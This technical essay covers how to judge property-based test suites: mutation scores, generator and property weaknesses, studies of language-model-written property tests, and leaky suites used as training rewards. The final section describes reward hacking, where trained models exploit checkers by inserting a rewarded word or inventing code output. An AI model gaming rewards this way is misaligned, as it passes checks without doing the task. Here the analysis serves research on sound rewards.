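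For property suites the 32.2% is the more relevant figure, because no property, however strong, can reject a program on inputs where its output is right. The experiment by Hamidi and colleagues shows that killing as many mutants as the pool of tests allows leaves many model-written faults undetected. It does not establish their broader conclusion that mutants do not couple with the faults of language models as they do with human ones. They chose hard faults, and the full pool triggered only 32% to 62% of them, depending on the benchmark, so no selection from the pool could have done much better. They also had no matching set of hard human faults for comparison.

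Settling this would require computing both the mutation score and the false-accept rate of the same property suites, with the false-accept rate measured on wrong programs that a model wrote for the same tasks. Nobody appears to have published this. Hamidi and colleagues used model-written programs but tested them with ordinary tests instead of properties. The correlations that Zhao and colleagues report are based on bugs made by humans.

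The study would need several suites of different strength for each task, since with only one it would be hard to tell a strong suite from an easy task. It would also need two batches of programs, one the model wrote without access to the suite and one it wrote after repeated feedback from the suite. The ranking might hold in both batches, but the level only in the first.

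## How much of the score comes from the inputs tried

Two property suites can get nearly the same mutation score for unrelated reasons, because a suite can reject a program only on inputs that its generator produces. When both suites try all 27 lists of three symbols, "in order, same symbols" scores 97.4% and the complete suite, "in order, same counts", scores 100%. If the complete suite's generator instead draws 100 lists at random, each list has a 2.3% chance of never being drawn, in which case all 26 faults on it survive. On average, the complete suite then misses 16 of the 702 single-input faults and scores 97.7%.

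Only a new property can catch the 18 faults that survive "same symbols". The faults that survive the complete suite violate its properties, but only on lists the generator didn't draw. Catching them takes more inputs or a better generator, and new properties won't help. A tester can't tell from the scores alone which of these changes is needed.

### The chance that a fault escapes

An input exposes a fault if the program gives a wrong output for it and that output violates a property. If a share p of the generated inputs exposes a fault, the probability that n independent inputs all miss it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

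QuickCheck runs 100 inputs by default. If each input has a probability p = 2% of exposing a fault, all 100 miss it about 13% of the time, since 0.98<sup>100</sup> is about 0.13. Finding the fault takes 1/p inputs on average, or 50 here, but it takes 149 to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

Running more inputs can therefore help show why a fault survived. If the extra inputs expose it, the properties were strong enough and the earlier inputs were insufficient. A fault that still survives may just need more inputs. If each input has only a 0.1% chance of exposing it (p = 0.1%), it escapes 100 inputs 90% of the time and 200 inputs 82% of the time, so a score can seem to have levelled off while many such faults remain. It is also possible that p is exactly zero, either because the properties permit everything the program does wrong or because the generator cannot produce the inputs that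 matter. For example, a sorting test that generates only non-empty lists will never expose a crash on the empty list.

### Eight faulty search trees

Hughes measured the effects of both causes in his library of search trees. He wrote eight faulty versions of the library and ran all his properties on each. The simplest properties, called validity properties, require every operation to return a properly ordered tree.

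| Operation | Fault | Caught by validity properties |
|---|---|---|
| `insert` | Discards the old tree and returns only the new entry | No |
| `insert` | Adds a duplicate entry if the key is already present | Yes |
| `insert` | Leaves the tree unchanged if the key is already present | No |
| `delete` | Loses the part of the tree above the deleted key | No |
| `delete` | Compares keys the wrong way round, so it works only at the root | No |
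| `union` | Assumes that all keys in the first tree come before those in the second | Yes |
| `union` | Assumes the same whenever the first tree has the smaller root key | Yes |
| `union` | Sometimes keeps the second tree's value when both trees contain a key | No |

Validity properties missed five of the eight buggy versions. Those five always return a properly ordered tree with the wrong contents, so no input can make a validity property fail, and p is zero with any generator.

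Postconditions, metamorphic properties and model-based properties did better, with at least one property of each kind catching each fault. One metamorphic property, which combines deletion, insertion and union, failed on all eight versions.

Some metamorphic properties missed faults because their conditions excluded the inputs that would have revealed them. One property requires that inserting two entries in either order gives the same contents, unless the keys are equal, in which case the later entry must win. It detected three faulty versions, while a weaker form that skips equal keys detected only one. A condition in a property can therefore exclude useful inputs, as a poor generator can.

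Hughes's generator builds trees with `insert`, so the fault that made `insert` add duplicates put badly ordered trees into the tests of every other operation. Seventeen properties failed, more than for any other fault, but some of them were about `delete` and `union`, which were correct. Hughes therefore left this fault out when he measured how quickly properties fail.

He paired each of the remaining seven faults with each property that detects it. For each pair, he searched for a failing input 1,000 times with different random seeds and recorded the mean number of tests needed. The last column below applies the escape formula to the slowest pair. The results are approximate because QuickCheck starts with small inputs and gradually enlarges them.

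| Kind of property | Fastest pairing | Slowest pairing | Mean over pairings | Chance that the slowest misses in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition | 7.1 tests | 245 tests | 77 tests | 66% |
| Metamorphic | 2.4 tests | 714 tests | 56 tests | 87% |
| Model-based | 3.1 tests | 9.8 tests | 5.8 tests | 0.002% |

A tester who ran the slowest metamorphic property once, with the default 100 inputs, would usually record the fault as a survivor, even though the property forbids it.

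Logically equivalent properties can differ in how quickly they find a fault. Two properties of `union` permit exactly the same programs over all possible inputs, but for the same fault, the postcondition needed 50 tests on average and the model-based property needed 8.4. The postcondition looks up one random key in the merged tree, while the model-based property compares every entry. The averages imply that the model-based property fails on about 12% of inputs and the postcondition on about 2%, so the random key reveals a wrong merged tree only about one time in six. Over 100 tests, the postcondition would miss the fault 13% of the time and the model-based property about three times in a million.

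This makes weak properties hard to distinguish from weak generators. The tester could fix the postcondition by checking all the keys, which changes the property, or by choosing keys more likely to be in the trees, which changes the generator.

Hughes tried the second kind of change on his random keys. Over a million tests, a random key was present in a separately generated tree 20.8% of the time. Drawing keys from a smaller range raised this to 55.4% and raised the chance that two random keys were equal from 3.3% to 9.3%.

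One faulty `insert` leaves the tree unchanged if the key is already present. The general postcondition for `insert` looks up a second random key afterwards, so it can catch this fault only if the first key was already in the tree and the second key equals the first. If we treat these conditions as independent, we can roughly estimate that both hold in about 0.7% of tests with the original keys, so a run of 100 tests misses the fault about half the time. With the smaller range of keys, both hold in about 5% of tests, and the same property misses the fault in about one run in 200.

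### Faults that never enter the count

Hughes studied one small library, using faults he had planted himself. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, surveyed 426 existing Python programs that use Hypothesis, sorted the property-based tests into 12 categories, and ran mutation testing on the test suites of 40 projects.

The average property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which is good evidence that property-based tests are worth writing. But each property-based test runs many inputs, so this per-test comparison doesn't separate the value of the properties from the value of the extra inputs.

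Property tests that check for exceptions, membership in a collection, or types were over 19 times more effective at finding mutants than the other kinds. This is surprising for type checks, because they permit almost any wrong answer of the right type. The difference may arise because small edits to Python code often make it fail in crude ways, or because these tests run more of the code.

Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of inputs, and the first 20 caught 76% of the mutants that their tests caught at all. This percentage doesn't show whether 20 inputs are nearly enough, because it excludes the mutants that the tests never caught. If the tests caught 100 mutants, 76 of them within 20 inputs, the figure would be 76% whether they missed no mutants or 900.

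Rare faults are especially likely to be missing from the count. A fault with p = 0.1% has a 2% chance of appearing within 20 inputs and a 10% chance within 100, so a count based on 100 inputs would miss most such faults. It would also miss every fault that satisfies the properties. Even the number of mutants that Ravi and Coblenz found rose by nearly a third when they continued past 20 inputs.

### Finding out why a program survived

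If a reference solution is available, a tester can settle the cause for a particular wrong output:

1. Find an input on which the survivor's output is wrong.
2. Check the properties on that input.
3. If a property fails, the generator missed the input. If every property holds, the properties permit that wrong output.

A faulty program can survive both because the properties permit one of its mistakes and because the tests never tried an input that exposes another. For example, a sorting program might turn 010 into 011, which "in order, same symbols" permits, and leave 210 unsorted, which it forbids. Either a new property that forbids the first mistake or a generator that produces 210 would catch this program, but only the new property would catch a program that makes just the first mistake.

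Finding an input that exposes a fault is the hard part. For small domains the tester can try every input, as we did with the 27 lists, so any faulty program that survives must satisfy the properties. For larger domains, tools try inputs in order of size and stop when time runs out. Keles and colleagues compared two such tools for Haskell on faults that each violate a known property. With a limit of 60 seconds, LeanCheck exposed the fault in 82% of cases and SmallCheck in 35%.

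The difference may come from how quickly the tools move on to large inputs. Only 1% of SmallCheck's first thousand trees were properly ordered, and some already had ten nodes. LeanCheck's first thousand had at most four nodes, and 13% were properly ordered. SmallCheck also solved 17 more cases when a property's tree arguments came after its other arguments instead of before them. "Exhaustive" testing of this kind covers only the inputs reached before the limit, so a survivor might still violate a property on the next input.

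Another approach is to keep the properties fixed and change the generator. In the same Haskell experiment, a hand-written generator that produced only valid inputs exposed the fault in all 167 cases. A generator derived automatically from the data types missed 43, where a miss meant failing to expose the fault in at least one of ten trials. The same properties would score 100% with the first generator and 74% with the second.

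Larger inputs can make a fault harder to find. One faulty `delete` removed a key only if it was at the root, and the property deleted two keys in both orders and compared the results. This exposed the fault only if one key was at the root and the other became the root after the first deletion, which is less likely in a large tree. When Keles and colleagues increased the trees from three nodes to 30, this fault took many more tests to find. Trying several generators should therefore include trying several input sizes.

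If any of the generators produces an input that exposes a survivor, the original inputs were inadequate. If none does, the tester still doesn't know whether the properties permit the survivor or every generator missed an input that would expose it. A solver can sometimes determine which by searching for an input on which the survivor violates a property. If it proves that no such input exists, the survivor satisfies every property on all inputs. Amaral and colleagues used a verifier instead of test inputs, so none of their survivors remained because a generator had missed an input.

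Inspection can also show where a fault's effects stop. Xu and Tao replayed every test on the correct program and on each mutant, and compared the internal state and visible output after each step. For three of the five surviving mutants, neither ever differed, so no assertion on the existing inputs could have caught them. For the other two, the tester can either add inputs or let the checks see more of the internal state. One of these two mutants remembered only the most recent event, so it would accept a repeated event if another had arrived in between, but no test included that sequence.

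In *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) automated the comparison for ten open-source Java programs with ordinary tests. Their tool runs the original program several times and ignores any memory location that varies between runs, such as one that holds the time. It then runs each surviving mutant and compares the remaining memory that a test could reach with the original program's. Every difference is a place where an added assertion would kill the mutant. In some projects, such assertions could kill up to 84% of the survivors without any new input.

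So the inputs were often good enough and the checks too weak, the reverse of what Xu and Tao found for most of their survivors. The 84% doesn't carry over directly to properties, because a property has to hold for every correct program, while an added assertion can compare a value with whatever the original program produced. Some of the differences may be in internal details that can differ between correct programs.

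### Coverage measures for metamorphic testing

Mutation analysis is slow on large programs, so researchers have looked for measures that need no mutants. Two measures for metamorphic testing, unlike ordinary code coverage, are meant to reflect both the inputs and the relations between runs.

*Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extends an ordinary coverage goal, such as reaching every statement, by counting the relations checked on the inputs that reach each statement. The tester picks a target number of relations, k. Each statement's score is the largest number of relations checked on any single input that reaches it, divided by k and capped at 1. The final score is the average over all statements.

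Their worked example is a program for sines and cosines with eight statements and k = 3. The best input has one relation for two of the statements and two relations for five, and no input reaches the last. The average is (2 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3 + 0)/8, or 1/2. (The paper prints 11/24, because it gives one statement a credit of 1/3 where its own table supports 2/3.)

In tests on mutants of seven programs, detection rose with k, the number of relations per input, but gained little beyond two or three. Two were enough with the most demanding coverage goal, probably because that goal already required many more inputs. More inputs can therefore partly make up for fewer relations. But the measure counts relations and does not account for which faults they permit, so the score can be high even if every relation permits the same fault.

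In *Metamorphic Coverage*, Ba, Jiang and Rigger (2026) instead count the code that only one of the two runs in a pair executes. Their example is a function that should return the absolute difference of two numbers. It correctly returns x − y if x is larger, but otherwise returns y − x + 1 instead of y − x.

One relation requires the same result when the inputs are swapped. The function returns 2 for (2, 3) and 1 for (3, 2), so this relation catches the fault. Another relation requires the same result when the tester adds a constant to both inputs. The function also returns 2 for (5, 6), so this relation holds. Adding a constant never changes which number is larger, so both runs always take the same branch and the relation misses the fault on every input. Ordinary coverage can be 100% for both relations, but metamorphic coverage includes both branches for the swap and is zero for the added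 constant. The zero correctly indicates a weak relation rather than a lack of inputs.

The code counted by the measure overlapped with the eventual fix for 50 of 64 known bugs in databases, a compiler and solvers. But metamorphic testing had found all 64, so this comparison, like the 76% figure, leaves out bugs that no relation exposed. The measure was also 359 times faster than mutation analysis on average, though much of that average comes from one solver on which mutants often hung. For the two databases, it was about 50 and 100 times faster.

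The measure can also help improve a generator. When Ba and colleagues used it to steer the generation of database tests, they found 41% more bugs than when they steered by code coverage. But the measure can be too high or too low. If one run executes all the code and the other does almost nothing, it is close to 100% even though the two runs give little to compare. For a program that only adds 1,000 to its input, it is always zero, but the relation "a larger input gives a larger output" still catches an overflow.

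## What property-based tests written by language models pin down

When a language model writes a property-based test, it writes both the properties and the generator, and either one can let a wrong program through. The model can also write a property that correct programs violate. In an early study by Vikram and colleagues, most tests either crashed or failed on correct code, so there was no point in measuring how strong they were.

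The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro the documentation of 40 methods from ten Python libraries. In one setup, the model listed properties and wrote a single test in the same answer. In the other, it listed up to five properties in a first answer and then wrote a separate test function for each. They drew five samples per method and ran every test function 1,000 times. They called a test function valid if no run crashed and sound if no run violated an assertion.

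GPT-4 did best. The models are old, but the results show how two measures of the same tests can point in opposite directions:

| GPT-4's instructions | Valid and sound functions | Property mutation score | Documented properties covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step: list properties and write one test | 54 of 212 (25.5%) | 79.8% (89 mutants) | 7% of 200 |
| Two steps: list properties, then test each | 306 of 733 (41.7%) | 51.9% (480 mutants) | 20.5% of 200 |

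The mutation score in the first row is high because it counts only tests that were valid and sound. If GPT-4 wrote no usable test for a method, the score excludes that method, but its properties remain among the 200. The few usable tests were good at killing mutants, but the score doesn't reflect how few there were.

Part of the reason is probably that a single test function often contained several assertions, and one unsound assertion makes the whole function unsound. The researchers labelled 219 assertions by hand and judged 79% of them sound. If each assertion independently had a 79% chance of being sound, a function with five assertions would be sound only 31% of the time.

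Even the 20.5% is generous, because killing one mutant in one of the five samples was enough to count, and GPT-4 had written the list of 200 properties itself.

### Properties that hold for almost every input

Many of the unsound tests passed most of their 1,000 runs. One of GPT-4's tests concerned the ISO calendar, which numbers the weeks of a year. The test allowed a date's ISO year to be the same as its ordinary year or one later, but not one earlier. But 1 January 2021, a Friday, belongs to week 53 of ISO year 2020, so the test fails on a correct result.

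Only about 0.23% of dates belong to the previous ISO year, an average of six sevenths of a day per year. If the generator drew dates uniformly, a run of 100 would expose the false property only about 21% of the time, and a run of 1,000 about 90% of the time. Hypothesis doesn't draw uniformly, so the true figures differ. A tester who tries the property once on a correct program could easily conclude that the property is sound.

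Another GPT-4 test required a graph without cycles to have fewer edges than nodes. This holds for undirected graphs, but the generator could also produce directed ones. A directed graph with edges from A to B, A to C and B to C has three nodes, three edges and no cycle.

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) traces both missed bugs and false alarms to task descriptions that don't state what should happen in edge cases. A test writer who leaves such a case out may miss a bug, and one who guesses wrong rejects correct code. Giving the test writer an explicit list of rules reduced both errors. But missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the calendar documentation did state the rule that decides which year a week belongs to.

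Sometimes only a program's maintainers know whether a property should hold. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tested whether a function for the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. For the Julian calendar it sometimes didn't, and the maintainers replied that this was intended. The agent also expected `LookupDict`, a subclass of Python's dictionary, to behave like a dictionary, which its maintainers had never intended.

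The same agent found that NumPy's generator for the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, which that distribution rules out. The maintainers merged a fix for the bug. Vikram and colleagues assumed that the library was right whenever an assertion failed, so they would have marked a true property as unsound in any run that exposed this bug.

### Recall on planted bugs

Measuring how much a set of tests misses requires knowing where the bugs are, so Jing and colleagues built PBT-Bench by planting 365 bugs, grouped into 100 problems, in 40 Python libraries. A language model proposed the bugs and people reviewed them. Each bug violates documented behavior but leaves the library's own tests passing. An agent receives the faulty library with its documentation and existing tests, and writes a file of new tests.

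The bugs have three levels of difficulty. Triggering the 87 at level 1 requires at most one constraint on the input, such as a particular range of values. The 184 at level 2 require several constraints at once. The 94 at level 3 appear only across several calls or operations. One of them appears only when a configuration file splits a table into at least three sections with other tables in between.

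For scoring, a program runs each test function on the library with all of a problem's bugs present, removes one bug, and runs the function again. The agent has found that bug if some function fails the first time and passes the second. If two bugs each make a function fail, it will still fail after either one is removed, so it gets credit for neither. The property-testing prompt asks for one property per function, which should make such cases less common.

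With that prompt, eight models found between 42.1% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8, added later, found 81.2%. The eight models' average recall was 73% at level 1, 66% at level 2 and 55% at level 3.

The score does not penalise unsound properties. A false property normally fails on both versions of the library, which neither raises nor lowers the score, so an agent can add any number of doubtful tests without lowering its recall. The released data include the share of test functions that found a bug, but this doesn't measure soundness either, since a true property that finds no bug also lowers the share.

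That matters to anyone who wants to use the whole file as a property suite, because one false property is enough to reject a correct program. In one run, an agent wrote 96 property-based test functions for one problem. If each had a 99% chance of being sound, independently of the others, all 96 would be sound only 38% of the time. A suite can therefore have high recall on PBT-Bench and still reject the correct library.

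Models also still write a noticeable number of false properties. In a sample of 160 misses under the property-testing prompt, 21% involved an incorrect assertion. Another 31% involved a generator with the wrong range of values, and a further 31% involved misuse of `assume()`, a function that tells Hypothesis to discard an input. In one case, the bug affected only duplicate values, and the test discarded every input that contained them.

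These shares are weak evidence that generators cause most misses and weak properties hardly any, because a program assigned the categories by fixed rules, and no category covers a file in which no test touches the faulty behaviour. One bug often missed this way is in a two-way dictionary, where `update()` replaces the contents instead of adding to them if its argument is another two-way dictionary. About 70% of generated inputs would expose the bug once a test makes that call, but agents rarely wrote a test that did.

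The recall figures also give little indication of how many ordinary wrong programs the tests would reject. Jing and colleagues selected bugs that some property could expose, which makes recall higher than it would be on arbitrary faults. They also dropped or redesigned problems on which two reference models found every bug, which makes recall lower.

The benchmark's documentation may have further inflated the original results. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, noticed that the supplied files sometimes state the planted bugs outright. They rebuilt the documentation from the libraries' websites and tested two agents running on Claude Opus 5, which found 88% and 85% of the bugs. Because these agents had internet access and a newer model, their results don't show how much the leak inflated the original ones.

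### Asking for everything the documentation promises

Jing and colleagues also tried an open-ended prompt that didn't mention properties or Hypothesis. It asked for a test that fails on the faulty library and would pass on a repaired one. Switching from this prompt to the property-testing one produced changes in recall ranging from −8 points for Grok 4.1 Fast to +42 points for Opus 4.8.

With the open-ended prompt, Opus 4.8 typically wrote two test functions. It found at least one bug in 97% of the problems, but found all the bugs in only 12%. A third prompt required Hypothesis and asked for tests of the whole specification, but left out the list of useful kinds of property and the target of at least five tests. Opus 4.8 found 80.8% of the bugs with this prompt, so the list and the target added almost nothing.

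The third prompt introduced Hypothesis and the broader goal together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Opus 4.8 tended to stop early, which suggests that the goal mattered more. Qwen 3.6 Plus, a weaker model, gained 17.8 points from the third prompt and another 6.7 from the full version, so it did benefit from being told what to look for.

The results of Vikram and colleagues fit this pattern, since GPT-4 covered about three times as many documented properties when it had to write a separate test for each property it listed. Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, found a smaller gain on real bugs, using tests that were not limited to property-based ones. Agents that wrote down a component's contract before testing it detected 63.2% of 90 past bugs from Google's production systems over five runs, 9.8 percentage points more than agents that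 skipped the contract. Detection also correlated with how complete the contract was, though this may be partly because simple components are easier both to describe and to test.

### Counts of bugs in real software

Most studies of existing software count the bugs that tests find, because nobody knows how many bugs the software contains. Maaz and colleagues ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent looks for properties that the code or documentation supports, tests them, and reconsiders each failure before reporting it. It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

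Two of the researchers judged 50 of the reports, drawn from the 80% that a model had ranked highest. They concluded that 56% described valid bugs and 32% were worth reporting to maintainers. Before discussion, their verdicts agreed only modestly better than chance (κ = 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), so whether a bug was valid was partly a matter of judgement. The researchers reported five bugs they found interesting, and maintainers merged fixes for three.

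*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* applied the same agent, now running on Claude Opus 5, to ten programs beyond ordinary Python libraries, including compilers, databases, deep learning libraries, system software and engines that serve language models. The researchers reported 180 bugs. Maintainers confirmed 109, rejected three and had not yet decided on the other 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new, and other people had independently reported the remaining 44.

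Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The other 156 were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it checks what the program should return. This is good evidence that the properties constrained the programs' output and didn't only check that they ran without failing.

Keles (2026) reports in *Ephyra* that coding agents, writing both generators and properties, found an even larger number of bugs, 349 in 14 systems. In three of the five systems in one campaign, the property was that a program must behave like an established one, such as the standard Unix commands. A full comparison of that kind allows only one behavior on each input tried, but the tests reached only 27% to 36% of the code in those three systems. Keles also found that agents could improve a generator's score on the metric used to judge it without making the generator better at finding bugs.

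Three studies used versions of the agent by Maaz and colleagues, and the share of failures that were real varied widely among them. It was 56% of reports in the first study and 30% of a sample of distinct failures in the ten-program study. Shukla and colleagues tied 186 of 193 failing tests (96%) to a bug.

These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the agent became worse and then better. The 56% is for reports that the agent had reconsidered and a model had ranked, while the 30% is for failures from rerunning finished tests with new random inputs. The 96% comes from applications that coding agents had written from scratch, which probably contain more bugs than mature libraries. A language model also made the judgements behind the 96%, although people agreed with it on all 25 bugs they checked.

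None of these counts shows what the tests missed. The ten programs could have contained 70 new bugs or 7,000, so finding 65 doesn't show what share the tests caught. A maintainer's confirmation shows that one property was right and that one input violated it, but not what wrong behaviour the rest of the suite permits.

The 44 duplicates come closer to a test of recall, because other people found those bugs without the agent's help. To calculate recall, we would also need to know how many bugs the agent missed that people reported in the same features over the same period.

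### Bugs that one search finds and another misses

The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Shukla and colleagues compared two agents on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One wrote its first properties from the requirements before opening the code. The other, adapted from Maaz and colleagues' agent, saw only the code. The first found 126 candidate bugs with 566 tests, and the second found 113 with 1,384 tests. Only 70 of the 169 distinct candidates turned up in both searches.

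The second agent found 70 of the first agent's 126 bugs, or 56%. If it also found 56% of all the bugs, there are about 203 in total, and both agents missed about 34 of them. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

We can check this estimate on PBT-Bench, where the total number of bugs is known. The same two approaches found 321 and 309 bugs, with 288 in common. The calculation gives a total of about 344, which implies that two or three bugs were missed by both. The actual number was 23. Bugs that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other, especially when both run on the same model, so the calculation underestimates how many are left. The estimate of 34 could be too low for the same reason, although agents that look in different places would raise it.

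In the 25 applications, the bugs that agents found only from the requirements mostly involved wrong calculations or states. In a photo-sharing application, for example, following a public account should take effect immediately, but a request made while the account was private stayed pending after the account became public. About half the bugs found only from the code involved malformed or extreme input, which requirements rarely mention.

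Properties taken from code can also permit a mistake that the code makes consistently. A chat application had two copies of the rule for removing a member, and they differed on whether a member could remove another of equal rank. The requirements allow this, but the agent that saw only the code wrote a property requiring the two copies to match. Its test correctly failed, but the agent suggested changing the correct copy to match the wrong one. The repaired program would satisfy the property and violate the requirements.

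Different models and prompts miss different bugs too. Jing and colleagues count a bug as reliably found if a configuration finds it in at least two of three runs. The best configuration, Sonnet 4.6 with the property-testing prompt, reliably found 86.8% of the bugs. The 16 configurations of the eight original models together found 99.5% of the bugs, or all but two.

But half of those configurations used the open-ended prompt and wrote ordinary example-based tests, so the 99.5% doesn't measure property-based tests alone. Just adding Sonnet 4.6's example-based tests to its property-based ones raised the total to 95.1% and accounted for 30 of the 46 bugs gained. The two kinds of test also complemented each other in the small study by Tanaka and colleagues. Pooling tests also pools their false properties, which recall does not count.

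### What the tests check and what they cannot see

Language models labelled the source and kind of each property in a sample of 500 tests from *A Multi-Domain Study*. Of the properties, 78% came from documentation and 14% from code. For the engines that serve language models, 38% came from code, so those tests are at greater risk of accepting whatever the program already does.

In 54% of the tests, the main check was whether the outcome of a single call met a stated or calculated condition. Another 21% checked a relation between two runs of the program, and 19% compared the program with another implementation. Most of the rest checked that one operation undoes another, and 1.5% checked only that the program doesn't crash.

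These categories don't indicate how strong the properties are. A single-call test might check only that a number isn't negative. One for the job scheduler cronie, however, contains a 92-line model of the manual and requires the program to list exactly the times the model predicts. It failed because cronie listed a Monday for a job scheduled only on Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday.

A strong check can still miss a whole class of errors if the test discards the inputs that would reveal them. One test for the database PostgreSQL compares two ways of calculating a value but skips any query that the server rejects, so it can't detect when the server wrongly rejects a valid query. A test for the compiler Clang has the same gap because it skips programs that don't compile. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe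 a cruder case, in which the agent had wrapped an entire test in code that suppressed every error. The agent noticed this on review, and the test then exposed a bug.

Some documented behaviour never appears in a program's output, so a tester can know the right property and have no direct way to check it. Cronie's manual explains which lines of a schedule are settings and which are jobs, but the program doesn't report how it has read a line. One generated test got around this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. It wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question, so an error meant cronie had read that line as a setting.

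The finished tests can also miss bugs that the agent found while developing them. While testing a PyTorch function that rearranges arrays, the agent found and reported that the function fails when the caller gives no dimensions to rearrange. The final version of its test no longer generates such calls, so running it again would not expose the bug.

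## How strong a suite must be before it serves as a reward

Developers have begun to use property-based tests as a training reward. In *Option-GRPO* (2026), a model learns to write code for unfamiliar software libraries. A program earns 0.7 if its output has the expected type and 1.0 if it passes property-based tests, which a tool derives from the library's type annotations and source code. Some of these tests check that the output has the right type and shape, or that two identical calls give the same result. A program that always returns the same array of zeros can pass all the tests of this kind. Other tests cover edge cases and the assertions in the source code, so how many wrong programs they exclude depends on what the library's programmers asserted.

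Researchers disagree about how much such gaps matter. Some think a suite is good enough if it accepts most right programs and rejects most wrong ones, because any filter that favours right programs is better than no filter. Others argue that training finds whatever earns the reward, so the easiest wrong program that passes matters more than how the suite performs on average.

### The ratio that ideal training preserves

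Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the first view a mathematical form. They define J as the share of right programs that a checker accepts minus the share of wrong programs it accepts. In their model of training, wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. Errors that don't change the sign of J affect only how fast this happens. When they trained a small model on Python tasks and flipped some rewards at random, learning reversed where J crossed zero, as predicted. A suite that accepts every right program and 5% of the wrong ones has a J of 0.95, so on this account it is more than good enough.

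A property suite doesn't flip rewards at random, though. To see what difference that makes, suppose that a program's reward r is 1 if it passes the suite and 0 if it fails. Training often includes a penalty for leaving the starting model, so the model maximises its average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by setting the derivative for each program's probability to zero:

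```
π*(y)  ∝  π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)
```

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes program y, and π*(y) is that probability after ideal training. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work on control theory from 2005 and 2007.

Before rescaling, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing program by exp(1/β), whether the program is right or wrong. In the earlier four-cell example, 10% of programs were right and all of those passed, along with 5% of the wrong ones. If β is 0.2, the factor is about 148:

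| | Before training | After ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 10% | 66% |
| Wrong, accepted | 4.5% | 30% |
| Wrong, rejected | 85.5% | 4% |

Training makes correct programs far more common, but the share of correct programs among those that pass the suite stays at about 69%. Ideal training therefore gives almost the same result as sampling programs until one passes, and the formula for the share of passing programs that are correct predicts how good the model can get. Correct programs become more common whenever the suite accepts a larger share of them than of wrong ones, that is, when J is positive.

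By both calculations this suite helps, but Rad and colleagues predict that wrong programs will disappear, while the fixed ratio leaves 30% of them. The results differ because the two calculations treat the 5% differently. If the errors are random, every wrong program passes one time in twenty, so in the long run it earns much less than a right program. But a fixed suite passes the same one in twenty wrong programs every time, and those earn exactly as much as right ones.

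Property-based tests can make both kinds of error. If each run uses fresh inputs, a faulty program that the tests miss in 13% of runs receives an average reward of 0.13, while a wrong program that satisfies every property always receives 1. Drawing new inputs for every reward should therefore make many of the generator's misses fairly harmless, but it can't help with weak properties or with faults that appear only on inputs the generator never produces.

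### When wrong passers gain ground

The ratio stays fixed only at the ideal optimum, and the penalty that defines this optimum is often tiny or absent. Tan used none when training on Dafny programs, and Huang and colleagues set its weight to 0.001. Without a penalty, every mixture of passing programs earns the maximum reward, so the formula no longer determines which mixture the model learns. That depends on which programs the model happens to find and how quickly it learns them.

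Training favors programs that are already common. Rad and colleagues study GRPO, a widely used method that compares each program's reward with those of other programs sampled for the same task. In their model, the right answer that is most common at the start eventually crowds out the other right answers, because training samples and reinforces it more often. A wrong program that always passes earns the same reward as a right one, so it should be able to crowd out other programs in the same way. Suppose the 10% of programs that are right consist of five different solutions with 2% each, and the 4.5% that are wrong but pass all make the same mistake. Programs with that mistake would then be the most common kind that passes and would take over, although the false-accept rate is still 5%.

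Training can also reach programs that the starting model almost never wrote. With the penalty weight β at 0.2, the probability of a wrong program that passes the suite rises only from one in a million to about seven in a million. Without the penalty, its probability has no such limit once the model has sampled the program and received the reward. Tan's first run made about 200,000 verifier calls, so a habit that appears in one program in 10,000 would turn up about 20 times.

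Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when a checker accepts wrong answers that are easy to find. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an exact checker altered to also accept certain wrong answers. One version accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The models learned to begin with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but their improvement stalled. Another version accepted any answer containing "python". The models then wrote Python-like code and invented its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

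The outcome depended on how common a rewarded pattern was at the start and whether answers with that pattern tended to be right. Common patterns that went with wrong answers led to collapse, while patterns that went with right answers led to a plateau. Rare patterns that went with wrong answers usually died out. Training therefore doesn't find every survivor, which counts against the strictest form of the worst-case view.

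Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the average view. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. A second accepted only those on one side, so it accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet it led to worse results. The one-sided checker probably pushed the model steadily towards answers that were too high or too low. Adding a property to a suite can therefore improve every measure of strength and still make training worse.

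These errors were planted in a simple arithmetic task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used errors that occur naturally in the tests for MBPP. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with about 105 extra tests per task instead. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks. As the fixed ratio would predict, the share of wrongly rewarded programs was at its long-run level from the first training steps, even though Zhang used no penalty.

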